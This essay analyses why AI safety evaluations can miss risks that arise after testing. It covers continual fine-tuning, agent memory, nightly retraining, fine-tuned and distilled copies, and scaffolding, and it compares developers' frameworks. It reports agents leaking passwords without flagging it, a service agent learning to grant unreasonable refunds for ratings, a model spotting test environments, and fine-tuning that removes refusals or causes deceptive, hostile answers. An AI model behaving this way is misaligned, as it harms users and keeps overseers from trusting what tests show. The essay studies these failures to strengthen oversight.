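Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained a small chat model, Llama-2-7B, on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 ordinary examples in each round. They measured safety with a score out of 100 that combined refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. Llama's score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, and the score of a second small model, Mistral-7B, fell from 88.7 to 39.2. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also attributes such losses to fine-tuning itself, because they occur even when the training data is harmless.

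Guo and colleagues developed a method that avoided most of the damage by steering training away from the parts of the weights most important for safety. After each round, the method tests refusals on 200 harmful requests and adds safety training if refusals have dropped more than 5% below their original level. With this method, Llama-2-7B kept a score of 85.2 and learned the new subjects almost as well. It needed the extra safety training only three times in fifteen rounds, so most of the protection probably came from steering the training rather than from the test afterwards.

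A model that generates its own training data can become less safe gradually. Shao and colleagues had two small models invent and solve programming problems for 200 training steps, and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety drifted downwards throughout, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered little of the loss in the model they tried it on, raising its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

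Memory had an equally large effect without any training. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. It fully succeeded in producing harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still didn't lead to working harmful code. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

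Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent stayed stable until round 60 of 100, when its safety collapsed. Its logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear.

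An agent with memory can accumulate violations for reasons other than its memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an old Enron mailbox, violations accumulated over time, but the same happened with an agent without memory, because the company was collapsing and its emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore gave agents the same test questions at different stages of memory growth, without letting them save the answers, and counted a violation only if an otherwise identical agent without memory answered safely.

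In simulated medical and university offices, agents that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of 30% to 50% as their memory grew. An agent that mainly used recent records often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen questions produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

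They also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in agents with access to a user's files and passwords. Before each of 20 tasks, they added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work to the agent's memory. The agents leaked passwords more often as this material grew, in all seven combinations of model and software. Opus showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on another. No agent pointed out the problem.

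These experiments show that a safeguard tested on a fresh system can be much weaker on one that has been in use for a while. They measured refusals, privacy and carelessness with passwords, not help with bioweapons, so they do not show that memory would push a frontier model over a catastrophic threshold.

### A new model every night

Suppose a developer trains its model each night on the day's conversations and redeploys it each morning. If the developer publishes a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic does, the model will go through roughly 90 to 180 sets of weights between reports. At Composer's fastest pace, the number would be about 430 to 860.

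Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report covers the models in public use on a "coverage date", which can fall up to 30 days before publication. For the model that updates nightly, the assessed weights would formally be those in use on that date. Users could have weights 30 updates newer by the time the report appeared, and about 210 updates newer just before the next one.

The answer is less clear when testing takes more than a day. Suppose the evaluators need three weeks. If they save one night's weights and test only those, they will finish assessing that model weeks after people stopped using it. If they instead test whichever model is in service each day, the biology result will come from one set of weights and the hacking result from another, so no single model will have undergone all the tests in the report.

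Testing every set of weights thoroughly isn't realistic. Anthropic's original policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, but Anthropic extended the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A better approach would be to test one set thoroughly and show that the others are close enough to it. Anthropic already expects to analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. For the nightly model, the safety argument would depend mostly on that justification.

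Testing would give less assurance if each customer had a separate copy that learned from that customer alone. Jackson and colleagues are already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Suppose there are a million copies, and the developer tests 1,000 at random and finds nothing wrong. It is then unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the copies are faulty, but that could still mean 3,000 faulty copies. A low average fault rate is also of limited use when one dangerous copy could do great harm, and a customer with bad intentions would be training their copy on conversations likely to make it dangerous. The developer could reduce the risk by limiting how far any copy's weights may move from the shared weights.

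### Whether a quick test is enough

The best reply is that few of these nightly changes matter. A day of feedback on code suggestions won't teach a model virology. To catch the rare update that makes the model worse, the developer can run a regression test, a short automatic check that nothing has deteriorated, and keep yesterday's weights if the new ones fail. Cursor already tests each version of Composer before release, and the check that Guo and colleagues ran took about five minutes per round.

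This could work, but the test would have to measure whatever the original safety judgment relied on, whether that was the model's lack of an ability or its refusals. A test of coding quality measures neither. Similarly, OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update because they didn't measure it.

The test must also detect slow or rare changes. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and that rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each night. A test with 200 questions has a typical error of about 1.5 points, so it can't reliably detect one night's loss. After 50 nights the total loss reaches 5 points, which should be detectable if the developer compares each result with the assessed checkpoint. If a fault appears once in 1,000 requests, a single 200-question test has an 82% chance of missing it. If the developer uses new questions every night and pools the results,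 the chance of missing it for a month falls below 1%. But during that month, a service with a million requests a day would produce the fault about 30,000 times.

Another condition is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Federico Cassano, who works on Composer, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment. Nightly training could make this problem worse if test questions leaked into the training data or developers kept adjusting the training until the model passed.

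Even a very good nightly test of the weights would miss changes in memory, because a model with fixed weights gets essentially the same result whatever its agents have written in their files. The developer would have to test agents with realistic memories of different lengths, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, but it can't test every customer's files in advance. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents with misleading memories, reports that fixed instructions in the prompt are not enough either.

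An alternative is to check memories when an agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university office, but judging by its overall scores, around half of its alarms were false. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without its memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends governing memory as a separate safety boundary, with controls over what an agent may write, keep, retrieve and delete. A framework could adopt such controls without reassessing the model, but it would have to cover the agent's files as well as its weights.

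## Fine-tuned, distilled and open-weight copies

If OpenAI has found that a model is below its High threshold, versions that the company distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", according to a footnote in its Preparedness Framework. The exception is a version that OpenAI has reason to believe is significantly more capable. (Quantising means storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model needs less memory.)

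Written out as an argument, the footnote looks like this:

1. The original model, or parent, lacks High capability.
2. Distilling, fine-tuning or quantising a model adds little dangerous capability.
3. If it does add a lot, OpenAI will have reason to suspect so.

Conclusion: the derivative lacks High capability too, and needs no extra protection.

The claim that small changes add little is more plausible for some changes than for others. Quantising discards information, so it is hard to see how it could add knowledge of virology, for example. It does let more people run the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), quantising allows the smaller of the two models to run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A distilled model usually ends up weaker than the model it imitates. Fine-tuning carries more risk because it brings in new material, which may be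 what the parent model lacked.

The footnote also treats parent models the same whether they were just below the High threshold or far below it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected in April 2025 that the company's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. His criticism is fair for most fine-tuned models. But the framework tells evaluators to consider fine-tuning a model themselves if OpenAI plans to release its weights, and OpenAI did such fine-tuning within four months.

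A derivative can also keep its parent's abilities but lose its refusals, or start behaving differently. The footnote doesn't address either possibility, which is defensible because it applies only when the parent is below High. OpenAI clears those parent models because of what they can't do, so it doesn't rely on their refusals. Refusals and behaviour matter much more when the parent is at High.

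### What a well-funded attacker could add

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools.

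One round of training cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities. The researchers also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown that it refuses such questions, without measuring its knowledge. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser.

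The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, on only one of the in-house biology tests, by a single point. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking.

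OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

This is good evidence for the footnote's premise about one model from 2025, but weaker evidence about models in general. Wallace and colleagues didn't expect dramatic gains because the model they fine-tuned had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A less thoroughly trained model might have more left to gain. They also left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to High there and they thought it "unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities". The hacking results make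 the second reason plausible, but it uses the footnote's premise as a reason not to test that premise.

### Lost refusals and changed behaviour

The premise about safeguards holds up much less well than the premise about capability. A determined attacker can train refusals away almost completely, and a careless user can weaken them by accident, as happened with the small chat model that lost about half its safety score after training on medicine, law and programming. The developer also can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computers. If a developer cleared a model because it refuses dangerous requests and the company watches for misuse, that reasoning doesn't apply to a downloaded copy.

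Fine-tuning can also change a model's propensities in ways nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for such broad changes in behaviour caused by narrow training.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is uneven. A fine-tuned model may answer some questions badly and others normally, so a short test could easily miss the problem. The researchers tried different learning schedules, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples.

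In the same study, the original model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be. If this holds for large models, a developer could use the original model to decide which questions to ask its derivatives.

None of this would trigger the exception in OpenAI's footnote, which, like Google's test for a substantial modification, applies only when capability rises. This is a problem for a weak model's users but hardly a catastrophe. It could, however, undermine the case for releasing a model with High capability. To argue that such a model is safe, OpenAI may claim, among other things, that it "consistently applies human values in novel settings", but a narrow round of fine-tuning could make that claim false.

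### What the frameworks require before weights are released

Meta has the most specific rules. If it is considering releasing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune the model through an online service, it will train the model in the dangerous subject to try to establish an upper bound on what it could do. In its hacking assessments, Meta tests the base model for internal use, the model with tools and scaffolding for products, and the model with fine-tuning as well for open weights. It updates its published report if a closed model later becomes open.

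Meta also requires its safeguards to withstand realistic attackers. For open weights, these include, in Meta's view, people who can continue training the model. For a model above its lowest risk level, Meta gives the example of requiring it to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests on a biology test, and 40% under typical attacks. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost none, so trained refusals alone could hardly meet Meta's standard for an open release. Meta could probably release weights only if the fine-tuned model still lacked the dangerous capability.

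OpenAI says evaluators should tailor their tests to the access it expects people to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. Google mentions scaffolding, computing power and "other augmentations" in its tests, which could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't say so.

Google also makes an unusual exception for open-weight releases. It normally wants strong security around the weights of a model that has reached a critical capability level, but it can accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The exception applies even to a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, for which Google recommends "exceptional security".

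This exception replaces only the security requirement. Before an external release, Google must still find that its deployment measures have made the remaining risk acceptable. That should be difficult for an open model, since Google acknowledges that releasing the weights may let people remove the safeguards. Google could meet the requirement most easily if other public models were similarly capable and had few protections, because it could then conclude that its own release adds little risk.

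OpenAI allows a similar adjustment, under stricter conditions, when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Comparisons like these made the gpt-oss release look safer, because existing open models already came close to it on most biology tests. But they can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new open model is only slightly better than the best one available. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase in risk, and after enough releases anyone can download a model that nobody would have released in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

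### Copies made from a model's answers

An outsider can distill a model without its weights by sending it a very large number of questions, collecting the answers and training another model on them. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

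Later campaigns were bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers activity the company disrupted up to August. WDEZ reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The Alibaba total is over nine times the combined total for the three companies Anthropic had named in February.

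The US government has made similar accusations. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

Some caution is reasonable here, since the accusers are competitors of these companies or a rival government. The advisory also seems inconsistent on at least one point, since it dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. Still, American developers can measure the traffic to their own models, and more than one of them has reported such campaigns. They can less easily tell how much the copying improved the other companies' models.

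OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract the private reasoning that the company's models produce while working through a task, in addition to their final answers. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

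Securing the weights can't prevent distillation, which only requires access to the model's answers. The developer has to rely on controlling who uses the model and detecting unusual use. The American agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. But an independent evaluator who sends thousands of automated questions from a new account might be mistaken for a distiller, and could end up testing a deliberately worsened model.

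Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems right, because whoever trains the copy chooses which answers to include and can leave out the refusals. But the original's safeguards still help limit what the copy learns. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the copy has no explanation from Claude to learn from.

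General skills are much harder to withhold. The six companies allegedly sought abilities such as coding, reasoning and working as an agent, which developers sell to ordinary customers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss lacked similar abilities when it failed at hacking. A company could therefore give its model much of what it needs for cyberattacks by distilling a good coding assistant, and a filter for dangerous requests wouldn't stop it because none of its requests would need to look suspicious. No one has shown how much a model would gain this way.

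### Who assesses somebody else's copy

OpenAI's footnote covers models that "we distill, fine-tune, or quantize", so it doesn't apply to derivatives that other people make. When outsiders fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can still inspect the training data, monitor the resulting model and shut it off. The developer can't do any of this when outsiders fine-tune open weights on their own servers. OpenAI says that once it has released a model's weights, it can't add protections or revoke access, and that other people will decide for themselves how to keep their systems safe.

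The European Union makes some of those people responsible. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the legal provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This exempts the many businesses that fine-tune a model to answer customers' emails. No regulator could review all of their models.

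The trouble is that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so a third would be 700,000 hours. If an hour costs $2, that comes to $1.4 million. An attacker with $1 million, the low end of the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined, would stay below the line. (The Commission counts computing operations, so dollars and hours are only a rough guide.)

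The threshold also rises with the computing power used to train the original model. If a developer uses a hundred times as much for its next model, outsiders can use a hundred times as much to modify it before they become responsible for the result. Yet there is no obvious reason why removing a large model's refusals should take a fixed share of the computing power used to train it. Modifiers therefore have the most freedom with the largest models, which are usually the most capable.

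The law can make an honest company assess its derivative model, but an attacker would ignore the requirement. For anyone who doesn't comply, the only assessment is the one the original developer did before releasing the weights.

### One test for a whole family of models

That assessment can cover many derivatives at once, because the developer has already tried to build the most dangerous one. If a skilled team with OpenAI's tools and a large budget can't push a model over a threshold, a hobbyist with a rented computer almost certainly can't either, so the developer doesn't have to find or test each derivative.

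The same approach would improve OpenAI's footnote, which assumes that small changes to a model add little capability. OpenAI could fine-tune each parent model aggressively once and record how close it came to the High threshold. Minor derivatives could then rely on that result, with a measured margin below High. If the parent reached High in the test, OpenAI could no longer presume that minor derivatives would stay below it, even if the version it planned to release scored well under the threshold.

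The result depends on how strong the attack was, though. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of improving the hacking model, and none added more than four percentage points. But they used fairly simple scaffolds, had no real examples of previously unknown software flaws in their training data, and didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They had some evidence that this last omission mattered little, since gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biology data as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model, and did about as well on the biology tests.

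Attacks also improve after a model's weights are released. Somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can fine-tune it with methods from 2026, or train it on the answers of a much stronger model. Wallace and colleagues tried the second approach with an early version of o3 as the teacher, and it didn't help with hacking, but the teachers available now are far better. Neither the developer of the original weights nor the developer of the teacher would have covered the combined model in its tests.

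A worst-case test measures how capable a model can become when somebody tries to make it dangerous. It gives little information about accidental changes in behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, which can arise when people fine-tune a model for some other purpose. Companies that fine-tune a model for their own use would still have to check how their version behaves.

The test can clear a family of models only if fine-tuning leaves them below the threshold. If fine-tuning takes a model over it, the developer can keep the weights private, but it can't make refusals that survive in every copy. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and called for new methods to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. Developers can't recall models already in circulation, but they could repeat the worst-case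 test each year with the latest techniques and warn people about what the copies had become capable of.

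## Capability as a property of the model, and what tools and scaffolding add

A customer can make a model more capable without changing its weights, perhaps just by giving it a debugger, letting it keep notes, or paying for fifty attempts at a problem instead of one. But developers tend to write their thresholds as if a model either has a dangerous ability or lacks it.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking if "the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". At the Critical level, OpenAI instead considers what "a tool-augmented model" could do to well-defended systems and, in biology, whether people could connect the model to laboratory equipment and have it produce a threat without human help. Anthropic mostly writes about "AI systems", and its threshold for misaligned AI covers only systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to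 sensitive assets. Nobody could tell from the weights whether a system meets these conditions, because they depend on how an organisation uses it.

### Four things that decide a result

Even for a single task, a model's chance of success depends on its weights, the scaffold, and how much computing power the user pays for. We can write this probability as *C*(*w*, *s*, *b*, *t*), for weights *w*, scaffold *s*, computing budget *b* and task *t*. "The model can do this task" doesn't specify *s* or *b*, so it can be true with one scaffold and false with another.

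Evaluators can't try every scaffold. They try some set *S* of them, spend up to some limit *B*, and report the best result they get:

test result = maximum of *C*(*w*, *s*, *b*, *t*) over all *s* in *S* and all *b* up to *B*

Users choose from a larger set, which includes scaffolds that nobody had written on the day of the test. Adding options can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the test result is a minimum for what other people may reach with the same weights. (This ignores luck, which can push a result from a few attempts either way.)

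Suppose evaluators try three scaffolds, and the model completes a hacking task in 2%, 5% and 11% of attempts. They report 11%, which is below the threshold of 20%. Six months later, somebody publishes a fourth scaffold, and the same model succeeds in 40% of attempts using it. The model now exceeds the threshold, although the evaluators measured correctly and the developer changed nothing.

A test result is a minimum for what is possible with a model, but some attackers may fall short of it. A criminal gang, for example, may well have worse scaffolds than the developer's engineers and so get worse results.

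### What the developers already accept

OpenAI draws the same conclusion in its Preparedness Framework. Because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It still wants that bound to be high, so its evaluators should use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time.

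Google tests "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which requires predicting what other people will build. It acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk, and says its evaluations must therefore be conservative.

Google makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into it than Google does. It can therefore judge this capability partly by how much its models are speeding up its own work. The scaffolds it tests are then nearly the same as the ones it uses. This reasoning would fail if a competitor found a much better way to organise research agents.

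Google also expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It argues that stolen weights are therefore less useful to a thief who lacks the workflows, and recommends a lower security level for a model that has substantially accelerated research than for one that could fully automate a research team. The argument is reasonable, but if much of the ability lies in the workflow, Google could also cross its own threshold by reorganising how its researchers use a model it has already tested.

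Meta describes its elicitation in the most practical detail. It gives the model "a task-optimized agent scaffold" and raises the token budget until performance stops improving or the model's context is full. Its staff then read the transcripts for failures they could easily fix. Meta also recognizes that a model can reach its critical threshold during the "buildout of scaffolding around the model", in which case Meta may continue development only if the risk is within acceptable levels.

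Meta's claim to capture "the upper bound of risk" applies to the model with the scaffolding and tools "available for the proposed deployment scenario". For an assistant inside Meta's own apps, where Meta writes the scaffold, the result might be close to an upper bound. It can't be one for a model that customers connect to their own software, because performance that has stopped improving in one scaffold may start improving again in another. New scaffolding that materially increases dangerous capabilities also requires a new report, which suggests that the earlier evaluation may not have captured the upper bound.

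### Fifty attempts at 5 percent

The simplest scaffold just runs the model again. Suppose a model completes a task in 5% of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so if the attempts are independent, all 50 fail with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

An evaluator who ran the task once would probably record a failure, and one who ran it ten times would still have about a 60% chance of seeing no success.

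Developers have allowed for this to some extent. Anthropic's original policy (2023) counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, on the grounds that somebody could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. It allowed roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, about the cost of a human expert for eight hours. At that price, 50 attempts would cost $50,000, which is little for a government but a lot for a lone novice.

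Meta also gives a model ten tries at each simple hacking challenge. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta concludes that its hacking risk is "moderate or lower" and doesn't require harder tests.

The 92% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, but a model usually has the same blind spots on every attempt. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model solves each task one time in twenty, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. In the second case, 50 attempts solve no more tasks than one.

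This makes a large difference to Meta's test. Suppose a model scores just under 75% with ten tries. If all the challenges are equally hard for it, each attempt succeeds about 13% of the time, and the model would score about 99.9% with 50 tries. If it always solves just under three-quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest, its score would stay the same with 50 tries. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by running many more attempts on a sample of the challenges that the model failed.

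Extra attempts also help only if the user can tell which one succeeded. In hacking, a program can usually check whether an exploit worked, so the attacker can discard 49 failures with almost no effort. A novice with 50 protocols for growing a pathogen, of which two or three are correct, has no such program. Picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%, and trying them one after another in a laboratory could take months.

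Failed attempts can have consequences in hacking too. If each failed attempt on a live network carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding falls from 92% to about 34%. Meta's harder tests account for this by requiring the model to get through a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms.

Repeated attempts should therefore help most when a computer can check the results and nobody is watching the failures. Searching for flaws in a copy of someone's software fits both conditions well, as does much of AI research.

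### One model, two scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, show how much a scaffold can matter even for the newest models. The test places a system in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (another word for a scaffold), at a cost of $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

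In November the updated GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026) also noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score needed a special setup.

| Model | Standard harness | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models | Difference |
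|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

On the standard harness, the newer model gained 7.6 points over the older one. Changing the setup added four to five times as much. (The adapted setup can't show how much better the newer model is, because both models are at or near the maximum score.)

ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and according to EconoTimes (2026), the run that scored 62.7% used the maximum reasoning effort. An evaluator could therefore have given the model a memory and maximum reasoning effort and still reported a score more than a third below what the same weights could reach.

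The headline on Constantin's article goes too far, though, because nobody has shown that a much weaker model would score 99.9% in OpenAI's harness. The score came from the weights and the harness together, and it can't be divided between them any more than a rectangle's area can be divided between its width and its height.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns unfamiliar games, so these numbers don't carry over directly to weapons or hacking. In a more relevant experiment from 2025, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues had models attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Large models that had to write their own low-level commands did not fully succeed on any of the networks.

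The researchers then built Incalmo, software that turns a model's high-level orders, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, into working commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of the attack's goals on nine of the ten networks, and even the smaller models fully succeeded on five. A developer that had tested only its large models, and only with ordinary tools, would have concluded that its models couldn't carry out such attacks. Current models make fewer mistakes with commands, so they may need less of this kind of help.

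The gap isn't always large. Wallace and colleagues found that their extra methods barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of scaffolding on one kind of task and assume it will be the same on others.

### How large a margin

If a test shows only the minimum a model can do, the developer needs to leave a margin for what better scaffolds will add before the next test. The current frameworks are vague about how large that margin should be.

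OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, and in its Frontier Governance Framework it promises "appropriate safety margins". The example it gives is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, which is a rule for doubtful cases rather than a distance from the threshold. The rule is cautious, but it works only if the evaluators realise how much they can't rule out.

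Google leaves a "safety buffer" of unstated size between its alert thresholds and its critical levels. If AI is progressing too fast for the buffer, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold. It may also change the threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. That could be a sensible correction to a badly chosen threshold, but it also lets a company use up its safety margin without admitting it. An outsider who doesn't know the size of the buffer would have trouble telling which had happened.

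Anthropic once specified a sixfold buffer, which it dropped in October 2024. Under its original policy, it aimed to design tests that a model would trigger while still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level, and it repeated the tests after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

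This arithmetic mainly protected against training a model too far between tests. To account for better tools and fine-tuning, Anthropic relied on repeating the tests every three months. Any capability a new scaffold added between tests had to fit within the remaining buffer, and nobody knew how to express that addition as effective compute. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because elicitation techniques were developing quickly.

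The original policy also included scaffolding in its definition of a dangerous model. A model qualified if it already had the dangerous ability, or if someone could bring it out for less than 1% of the total training cost using any of the best known methods, including scaffolding, tools, prompting and fine-tuning. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. This definition of capability is clearer than "the model can" because it states a budget. Evaluators still couldn't discover everything that $1 million might buy, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

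By May 2025, Anthropic had replaced the numbers with a judgment. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Its staff informally forecast how much these techniques would improve before the next full assessment. They also left "headroom" in case somebody stole the model or fine-tuned it, but noted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

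Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains neither a margin nor a standard for elicitation. The company now expects to justify its judgments in each Risk Report. This allows better arguments than a fixed number would, but readers can no longer know in advance what Anthropic will count as far enough from a threshold.

Developers could set a margin by retesting an old model, whose weights they still have, with this year's scaffolds and measuring how much its scores have risen. Suppose an old model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose from 20 to 32 in twelve months. A developer that plans its next assessment in six months might then add 6 points to a new model's score. If the threshold were 50, a new model that scored 40 would stay below it, but one that scored 45 would not. The method would underestimate sudden improvements, and a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would far exceed a 6-point margin.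 But it would produce a number for each risk area, which outsiders could later compare with how much scores actually rose.

### Assessing the model or the whole system

One response is that testing the model hard and leaving a decent margin is enough. A developer can't test thousands of customers' systems, many of which it will never see, but it can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse once, with excellent scaffolds and more computing power than most attackers could afford. If the model still falls well short, weaker systems built on the same weights should too. Elaborate scaffolds may also matter less as developers train models to use tools directly.

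The opposing view is that developers should assess the whole system, because the system causes the harm. On this view, a margin of unknown size gives little reassurance, and assessing only the weights leaves out the tools, permissions and workflows that determine whether a model is dangerous in practice.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 forum post, partly supported this view. It accepted Anthropic's six-month interval for the time being, but argued that once models are closer to being dangerous, people should be uncomfortable with a developer that relies on an assessment from the last six months and a buffer when it could test the final model before release. The post also recognised that such tests are expensive, delay releases and tempt companies to rush. These problems would be far worse if every new scaffold needed its own assessment.

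The first approach is the only practical one for misuse by outsiders, because the developer can't review the scaffold that someone planning a cyberattack will use. The developer has to estimate what the best available scaffold would achieve, add a margin, and update the estimate when better scaffolds appear.

The case for assessing whole systems is much stronger where the developer controls the scaffold, as it does for its own products and for the agents that do its research. The developer can then test the system people will use. Testing the model alone would also be least informative in these cases, because Google's threshold for accelerating research and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI both depend on how people use the model. Meta has shown that assessing whole systems is feasible by assessing Muse Spark Contemplating separately from its underlying model.

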